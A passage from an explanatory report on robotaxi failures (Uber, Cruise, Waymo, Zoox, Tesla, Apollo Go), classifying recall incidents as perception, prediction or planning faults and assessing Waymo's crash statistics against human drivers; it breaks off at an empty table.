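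This was partly a perception failure, but a system that had correctly recorded her positions should have been able to detect that she was crossing without identifying what she was. The discarded positions and the rule against braking were common-sense failures of the system as a whole, and they came from how engineers had designed it rather than from something a model had failed to learn.

Uber was relying on the operator to catch such mistakes, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With the factory braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than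 10 mph in the other three. A much simpler safeguard could therefore have made up for the missing common sense here. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

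Cruise (2024) published a heavily redacted analysis of the accident by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used the analysis to reconstruct the accident in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that the analysis presents Cruise as favourably as possible, so its admissions are more convincing than its defence of the company.

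At first, the car correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. While she was crossing its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the plan left little margin for anything unexpected. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

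She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predictions showed her and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other. That is a common-sense failure in prediction, since drivers know that a crash in the next lane can send people or vehicles into their own.

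After the Nissan hit her, the car tracked her only intermittently. Koopman says it acted as though it had forgotten her. It began to brake a quarter of a second before impact, and only because it had detected something unidentified in the road. It had no way to infer that a person it had been tracking two seconds earlier must still be nearby.

The decision to pull over had a different cause. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either kept the car stopped or pulled it out of traffic, depending on factors such as the impact's location and apparent severity. The woman was so close that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar, and the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It therefore pulled the car over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this.

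The car stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. The woman's legs were in view of one of its cameras throughout, but the software never identified them. The car finally stopped because her body was interfering with a wheel, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement.

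The car mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, which was a perception failure. But moving off was a common-sense failure in planning, because the car had registered a collision with something it was designed to treat as a possible pedestrian. It should have stayed still until somebody had looked. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because critics had complained about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic.

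Exponent found no faulty hardware and no software faults that could have contributed to the accident, so a check for broken parts would not have predicted it. Cruise recalled the software in 950 driving systems. A software recall formally notifies NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, of a safety defect, which the company usually fixes with an update. Cruise reported that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was.

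### Phoenix, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. The first Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and clipped the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later the second Waymo car hit the pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speeds and nobody was hurt.

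Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the fault to the prediction stage. It mentions no failure to detect the pickup and no fault in planning, though a planner that receives a wrong prediction can easily choose a bad path. Waymo doesn't say where the software predicted the pickup would go. It may have predicted the path from the direction of the pickup's body or wheels, as if someone were driving it. Adults know that a vehicle on a tow hook goes where the tow truck takes it, whichever way it is pointing. If the software detected the pickup and the tow truck correctly, its wrong prediction was a common-sense failure.

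The second collision is more worrying than the first because cars in a fleet that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas after one human driver misjudges a towed pickup, the next may well get it right. A software update can also correct the whole fleet. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions, and by 12 January it had finished all 444 cars covered by the recall.

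### Why rare cases keep happening

In its filing, Waymo called meeting a towed vehicle like this one "exceptionally rare". Cruise's chief executive described the San Francisco accident as an "edge case", and some of the company's staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Each event may well have been as unlikely as they said, but so many strange events are possible that a large fleet will keep encountering some of them.

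Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange situation, and each occurs on average once in a billion miles. Somewhere on the road, a car meets one of them every

1,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 100,000 miles.

Suppose a car meets one of a long list of rare situations every 100,000 miles, on average. One person might drive for several years without meeting any of them, but Waymo's fleet, which was driving over four million miles a week in February 2026, would meet about 40 a week. The rate of one per 100,000 miles is invented, but any long list of rare situations has the same effect.

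The example also shows why more driving helps slowly. If a situation occurs at random once in a billion miles, the chance that a fleet has met it at least once after *M* miles is

1 − e^(−*M*/1,000,000,000).

According to Tsui, Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Over that distance, the fleet would have met only about 16% of the kinds of situations that each arise on average once in a billion miles. After a billion miles, which would take nearly five years at four million miles a week, it would still have missed 37% of them. Situations like these make up the long tail that Davis and Marcus described.

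Even after a car has met a situation, engineers have to notice the problem, and their fix has to cover similar cases, such as a boat on a trailer as well as a towed pickup. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, but the software still didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Companies try to speed up this process with simulation. Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven billions of virtual miles, and that the company can now generate realistic camera and lidar data for events such as a car coming the wrong way. This lets engineers work on a rare event without waiting for it to happen, though someone or something still has to come up with the event.

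Human drivers can't rehearse every strange event either, but many of these events don't seem strange to them. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, estimates that about 95% of the situations in which self-driving cars crash or hand over control are routine for people. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes this as an interview remark, so the exact figure doesn't mean much, but it fits the accidents in Tempe and Phoenix. For example, a woman walking a bicycle across a road is unusual only for a system that lacks the general knowledge to handle the situation.

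Defenders of self-driving cars reply that people also handle novelty badly, which is a good point about sudden events. Exponent estimated that a driver takes two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus just over a second to brake to a stop from the Cruise car's speed. That makes at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 passed between the Nissan hitting the woman and the Cruise car reaching her. Most people would probably have hit her too. Software can react much faster. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, when she had just landed in its lane, so better software could have prevented the collision.

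The reply is weaker when there is time to think. A person who has just hit something can get out and look, and a person behind an oddly angled pickup can hang back until they can tell where it is going. People sometimes misjudge situations even when they have time, and some drive into floodwater and drown. But stopping to find out is a sensible response to many situations that nobody has planned for, and most drivers can think of it without having met the situation before.

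Programming a car to stop whenever it is unsure would not reproduce that judgement, because a stopped car can be a hazard too. In December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, many Waymo cars stopped and jammed major junctions.

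## The robotaxi failures of 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five software recalls, involving stopped school buses, floodwater, closed freeway lanes (twice) and police officers directing traffic. Nearly all drivers know what to do in these situations, so the recalls are some of the best evidence on common-sense failures in self-driving cars.

News reports usually describe what the cars did. To classify a failure, a reader also needs to know which stage of the software went wrong, and the recall filing is often the only public document with that information.

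### Finding the cause in a recall filing

A company that recalls driving software in the United States files a standard form, the Part 573 report, which NHTSA publishes. Waymo left the form's "Description of the cause" box blank in its filings on school buses (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), floodwater and construction zones, so readers have to look for the cause elsewhere on the form.

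| Part of the form | What it can reveal | School-bus filing |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive information | Which software versions had the fault | Releases from 20 August 2025 until the one of 5 November |
| Description of the defect | What the car did, and sometimes why | It drove on because it judged that it was in the way |
| Chronology | The incidents, and when the company understood them | First known event on 22 September, cause found in October |
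| How the remedy differs | What the company changed, which points to the stage at fault | Getting out of the way no longer outranks staying put |

The school-bus fault appeared with one software release, so something new in that release probably triggered it. The flood recall covers software going back to March 2022, which suggests the weakness existed for years before it caused trouble.

Other entries on the recall forms can mislead. All three forms estimate that 100% of the vehicles have the defect, which means that every car ran the same software, not that every car drove incorrectly. A software recall also rarely takes cars out of service. Waymo had finished updating all 3,067 robotaxis three weeks before it filed the school-bus recall, and the filing mentions no withdrawal, but Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that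 the recall had removed them from the road.

Because the company writes the filing, Koopman's advice about Cruise's crash analysis applies here too, and the company's admissions are more trustworthy than its reassurances. It also helps to check for a later version. Waymo first reported its construction-zone fault on 12 June 2026, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment letter. The 2 July version, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), adds the date by which every car had the new software.

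Even a detailed filing omits most of what an investigator would want. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about the school-bus incidents, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. It also asked when the car had requested remote assistance and how many times each car had ever encountered a stopped school bus. With those records, anyone could reconstruct an incident second by second, as the NTSB did for the Tempe crash.

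### School buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other traffic generally has to stop. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in September 2025 an Atlanta television station, WXIA, showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus with its lights flashing and stop sign out. The car had come out of a side street to the right of the bus. According to NHTSA, it crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, then turned left around it and continued down the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

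Waymo's filing attributes the fault to a conflict between two parts of its software. The first keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, and had been in use for some time without causing this problem. The second, a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new method, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

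By the four questions, these cases are fairly clearly common-sense failures. The car had detected the bus and was already yielding to it, so it was acting on the relevant rule. Adults agree on what to do, and Waymo intended its cars to keep clear of buses. But anyone who sees children climbing off a bus knows that the bus isn't about to leave, so a waiting car can't be holding it up. The failure began in prediction, and planning then turned the bad prediction into an illegal pass.

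Waymo's remedy was to change the software's planning so that it no longer puts getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. The filing doesn't mention any correction to the predictions, so the software may still misjudge what a bus is about to do, but that mistake should no longer make the car move.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars by late November, with help from cameras on all 519 of its buses. An NHTSA official asked Waymo about them in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Waymo's filing of 10 December lists only 12 citations nationwide. The figures needn't conflict, since Waymo counted only the citations it had traced to this fault, but several of Austin's incidents still have no public explanation.

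Some of those incidents may have had another cause. In *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Ekbatani (2026) reports that the district's head of transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, which matches the filing's description of cars stopping and then driving on. But he added that some cars passed without stopping at all, which a fault that makes a stopped car drive on can't explain. The filing mentions "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which may or may not have dealt with this.

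Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. On 20 November, the district's lawyer complained in a memo of five violations since then. However, Waymo was still sending out the update until 17 November, and its own list of citations ends on 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may have been running the old software. The violations are better evidence that Waymo announced the updates too soon than that the remedy had failed.

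The later violations are harder to excuse. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. According to Hafezizadeh, two or three more violations followed. Another happened on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car had been updated, and by the middle of that month the district's total had reached 24. A parking lot was perhaps the wrong place to test for this fault, because a car there is less likely to classify itself as holding up traffic.

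The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. When it announced the recall, it had said that "the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*), and it maintained that the November updates had meaningfully improved performance. No car had hit anyone in these incidents. Waymo's safety board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and in Austin they do it a little over 7,000 times a year. Comparing Waymo's 24 incidents with that figure requires knowing how often its cars met a stopped bus, which is presumably why NHTSA asked.

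On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In its notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the regulator said "a majority" of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, but the total number is not public.

The fact that a majority of the incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the period after the update was much longer than the one before. The faulty release had been in most cars for about nine weeks by 17 November, and roughly 25 school weeks remained before the summer. Even if the update had halved the weekly rate, those 25 weeks would have produced more incidents than the nine before them. The notice therefore shows that the remedy did not end the problem, but the remedy may still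 have reduced the rate of incidents.

Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, and *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this. Even leaving out the summer holidays, that covers several months of school. If this is right, something Waymo did after the recall probably worked better than the recall itself. But a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it and somebody follows up, so having no citations is weaker evidence than having no incidents.

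### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded stretch where the water was too deep or too fast to drive through. Its software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car slowed down and drove in.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane on a higher-speed road that may be too flooded to cross. The report does not explain why the software kept driving, so the mechanism has to be inferred.

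Waymo itself reports that the car detected the water, which nearly settles the question of detection. The word "potentially" leaves a little doubt, since the software may have rated the water as probably shallow, and slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle. But uncertainty about the depth should have been enough reason to stop. People can't judge the depth of brown water from behind a windscreen either, which is why safety campaigns tell them to turn around.

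It is harder to tell whether the software encoded the fact that floodwater is dangerous, but the filing limits the defect to higher-speed roads, which implies that the software does stop for such water on slower ones. If so, it had the fact in some usable form and failed to apply it on faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind. A planner that weighs the two risks could slow the car instead of stopping it, which would still take the car into the flood.

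Of the cases here, this one best fits the definition of a common-sense failure, because adults would agree on the right response and nothing suggests that the car had some other aim.

On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This didn't change what a car does when it meets deep water, so it wouldn't help with a burst water main on a dry day. In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report once it could describe one.

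### Construction zones

The construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles and two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo took its cars off freeways again the next day.

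Such clusters are typical of cars that share their software, like the two that hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix in 2023.

According to the filing, the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs, which would make these perception failures. Missing knowledge also played a part, because the closures had been planned in advance and the cars could have been given that information before they set off.

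According to the filing, the software in the cars near San Francisco gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception problem, and better training on pictures of cones might fix it. That training won't help if a car recognises the zone but enters anyway because it ranks something else as more dangerous, which is a planning problem. Waymo doesn't reveal how many of the seven cars had each problem.

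The ranking problem can arise in any planner that adds up penalties, because it will choose the closed lane if the penalties on every other path are high enough. A person might also swerve between cones to avoid a crash, but would then brake because people may be standing in the closed lane. Waymo's cars could continue "at speed", which was a common-sense failure in any car that had recognised the zone.

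Elliot Slade, a passenger near San Francisco, told The Washington Times (2026) that his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. His description is consistent with software responding to competing hazards, though a passenger can't see how the software processes them.

Press coverage tended to omit this distinction. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported only that the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures, without mentioning the ranking of hazards. Its link to the recall also leads to the flood filing, which covers a different defect. Waymo told ABC7 that it had "identified an area of improvement".

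Waymo's fix addressed both causes. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that has entered a zone. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

### Back in the closed lanes

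The problem returned in the autumn. Most of the events fall within a few days, and the sources don't entirely agree on them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280; Waymo updates its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
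| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public |
| By 18 November | Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files recalls over closed lanes and over manual traffic control |

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports the eight entries and the three of 9 November from Waymo's recall documents. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, attributes the Burlingame date to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). If both dates are right, the Burlingame cars are probably among the eight, but if one is wrong, they may be the three that Waymo dates to 9 November.

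The difference matters because of the update on 6 November. According to the recall filing quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days after the update. An entry on the 5th shows only that the June remedy was not enough, whereas an entry on the 9th shows that the update, which was meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, also failed to keep three cars out within three days of its release.

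Eleven entries in 40 days is about one every three or four days across the fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of them and called them "largely isolated incidents". The DMV called them "recurring incursions" and an "imminent hazard to public safety", noting that construction workers were present in the zones. Waymo has a point, because an individual car hardly ever did this. But the DMV's description is more accurate, because the cars share software and the incidents resembled those that led to a recall five months earlier.

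The new filing attributes the problem to the software "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This wording again combines perception and planning, so the eleven entries can't be classified as failures of one or the other. It's also unclear from the filing whether the June remedy didn't work as intended or the same problem had a new cause.

Reports also disagree on the size of the recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, while Rivers gives 4,488. The smaller figure matches the construction-zone filing from June, which covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system. The November recall covers the fifth and sixth generations, so the smaller figure probably comes from the June recall.

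The attempt to pass the police is the easiest of these incidents for a human driver to judge. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. The Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of it to slow it down.

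In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls encountering a traffic break soon after he moved to California. He had never heard of one and found it confusing, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because it was swerving with its lights on, which probably meant he shouldn't pass. This is common sense as Brachman and Levesque define it, since his usual routine no longer worked and ordinary experience was enough for him to handle the situation.

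This was probably a common-sense failure too, but the case is less certain than the flood. The car steered around the patrol cars, so it had detected them as vehicles. Nobody has published whether it also recognised them as police cars with their lights on. If it classified them as slow traffic, perception was at fault, though a driver would hang back from any car weaving across every lane.

The June remedy had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway is a similar situation, but the remedy's description does not cover it.

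The DMV's order applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets, saying that it wanted to evaluate its performance. Its cars kept running on ordinary streets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. The DMV wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complicated conditions before it lifts the ban, and it has set no timetable. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem, and keeping off the freeway was the only protection in place.

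Waymo described the two November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety and answered critics by pointing to its low rate of serious crashes compared with human drivers.

### An officer hidden from view

The other recall of 19 November followed a collision and concerned junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers's article describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped when told to, lost sight of the officer and drove on as if the order no longer applied.

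If the sequence is right, this was a failure of common sense rather than perception. The car had already detected the officer and recognized the signal to stop, and it needed only to retain that information for a few seconds. A person in the car couldn't have seen the officer during those seconds either, but would have known that someone who disappears behind a passing van is still there, and that an order to stop holds until somebody cancels it. The Cruise car in San Francisco had a similar failure when it lost track of the woman it had been following.

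Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Hogan raises harder cases that a fix for hidden officers might not cover. The person waving the car through a red light may not be an officer, or the police may direct the car onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. He expects companies to work through such cases one at a time, through recalls.

### The San Francisco blackout

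On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to traffic jams, and the company suspended its service that evening.

In California, drivers must treat a junction with a dark traffic light as an all-way stop and take turns. Waymo said afterwards that its software was designed to follow this rule, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But the software sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed, and the cars waited in the road.

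So the cars detected the dark lights and had the right rule, but did not always apply it without remote help. A human driver who had waited through several turns would have gone. The larger mistake was in the design of the whole system. Remote assistance is affordable because cars seldom need it and usually need it at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need it at once. With one worker for every 43 cars, the ratio Waymo gave two months later, only about 2% of the fleet can get help at the same time.

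Waymo responded by giving its cars information about local power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the flood case, a car had the opposite problem and went ahead when it should have stopped, so a general instruction to be more careful would not have fixed both.

### Other companies

Waymo appears most often in the public record of robotaxi incidents, partly because it has by far the largest driverless fleet in the United States and partly because its filings are detailed. Counts of known incidents are therefore a poor way to compare it with rivals that have fewer cars or disclose less.

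Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a case in May 2025 that closely resembles Cruise's. One of its empty cars was turning at low speed in San Francisco and braked to give way, and the rider of an electric scooter ran into it and fell beside it. The car then started moving again and completed its turn before stopping, though it didn't touch the rider again. Any driver who had just felt a person hit their car would stay put and look. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles so that a car would stay still when somebody might be very close to it after a collision. The remedy also improved how the software tracks people nearby, so perception may have contributed to the failure.

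Tesla's cases are harder to classify. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million of its cars, after reports that some had run red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic while using Full Self-Driving, a system that requires a human driver to supervise it. When such a car runs a red light, the software may have failed to detect the light, or detected it and driven through, and the driver also failed to step in. Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and in its first days a passenger's video showed a car entering a lane for oncoming traffic. Tesla, unlike Waymo, withheld the written descriptions from the crash reports that NHTSA published that year, citing business confidentiality, which makes the four questions very hard to answer for those crashes.

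In August 2025, a robotaxi from Apollo Go, the service run by the search company Baidu, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, China. Its passenger was reportedly unhurt. The mistake looks much like driving into a flood, but the widely shared pictures can't show whether the software failed to detect the pit or detected it and kept going.

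## Judging whether a self-driving fleet is safe despite such failures

A fleet can drive into floods and still have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, because people mostly crash for other reasons. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, cites federal figures showing that 41% of fatal crashes involved alcohol, 10% involved distraction and 2.5% involved fatigue. Software doesn't drink, text or fall asleep, and if it avoids most of those crashes, it can cause some unusual crashes of its own and still have fewer in total.

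Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven times in 40 days, while the fleet drove perhaps 23 million miles, or about one entry for every two million miles. By the company's figures, over two million miles on city streets, human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes and Waymo's cars 1.3. Even if every entry had injured someone, the fleet would still have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This comparison somewhat favors Waymo, because its crash figures exclude freeways, where the entries happened. A low crash rate is also not evidence that the cars respond properly to school buses, because none of their illegal passes ended in a collision.

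### Waymo's crash figures

In September 2026 Waymo claimed that its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). The figure covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, up to the end of June. It is based on a small number of crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58.

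A count as low as 3 depends partly on luck. The usual 95% interval around it runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The estimates for less severe crashes are more precise because those crashes are more common. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes in which anyone was hurt, against an expected 1,024, and about 80 in which an airbag went off, against an expected 437. Both are reductions of 82%.

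These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The six commonest types of injury crash show where the improvement comes from:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
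| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo does worst on rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of its total. The table doesn't show which vehicle was in front, but a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo's cars could also be causing some of these crashes by braking unexpectedly. Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) found that the other driver fled in 43 of 88 crashes, and mentions sudden braking as a possible cause. Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to such incidents. Drivers flee for many reasons, such as having no insurance, so the hit-and-runs are weak evidence about the braking.

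### The human drivers in the comparison

The expected numbers come from police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. These adjustments change the expected numbers a lot. The estimated human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 2.49 in Los Angeles, whereas Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected serious crashes. But even if the estimated human rate of serious crashes there were double the true rate, the expected total would fall only to about 42, and Waymo's 3 would still be 93% fewer.

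Waymo's own researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Scanlon and colleagues described the human benchmarks in 2024, and Kusano and colleagues compared them with Waymo's record over its first 56.7 million driverless miles in 2025. The reviewers checked the method but not the figures Waymo has released since.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group funded by insurers, has now done its own comparison. It took the crashes that self-driving companies had reported from 2021 to 2024 and judged which of them an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For injury crashes,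 the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. For all reportable crashes, Waymo's rate was only 35% below the human rate in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which no other company publishes. But Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than fivefold for an 82% reduction to appear when there was none.

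Critics have also objected that the two sets of crashes aren't comparable, because about a third of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, while Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo has already raised the human injury rate to allow for this, so the underreporting doesn't imply, as Carscoops suggests, that robotaxis are probably even safer than the figures indicate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which favours the human drivers. However, it doesn't count a crash as serious until it has obtained the police report. If late reports added two serious crashes, the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes would fall to 91%.

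In Zipper's article, Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to hurt. But airbags go off in empty cars too, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. The benchmark also includes older cars, which are less safe than newer ones. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars and 92% fewer than cars of all ages, so vehicle age explains very little of the difference.

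The objection about roads is harder to answer. Henry Liu, the University of Michigan engineer, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the figures for human drivers partly corrects for this, but those figures still include fast main roads that Waymo seldom uses. The comparison also can't be applied to freeways, where most of this year's trouble with closed lanes occurred.

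The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, which is fair for estimating what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced the current mix of drivers. But a passenger can't use it to judge whether a Waymo is safer than a lift from a careful, sober friend. A benchmark for such drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody records.

None of these objections comes close to explaining a reduction of about 80% in injury crashes. On city streets, Waymo's cars hurt fewer people per mile than the average driver. This is not evidence about other companies' cars. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, criticizes his article for blurring Waymo with other companies and notes that a city has to decide about Waymo in particular, not about robotaxis in general.

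### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

A researcher told Northeastern Global News (2025) that Waymo's statistics show its cars are no deadlier than cars with human drivers, but that calling them safer goes "one step too far". The data on deaths alone don't support even the claim that they are no deadlier.

The 3/*n* rule for a record with no failures applies to deaths per mile too. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

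e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

In 2013 the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Zipper gives a slightly higher American rate of one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million, which lowers the requirement to 240 million miles.

Waymo's fleet had nearly reached the first figure by June and had passed the second. At four million miles a week, it would have driven roughly 360 million by early December. But its record isn't clean. By about 127 million miles its cars had been in two fatal crashes, although they weren't directly responsible for either. Each death raises the bar:

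| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to rule out 1.25 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
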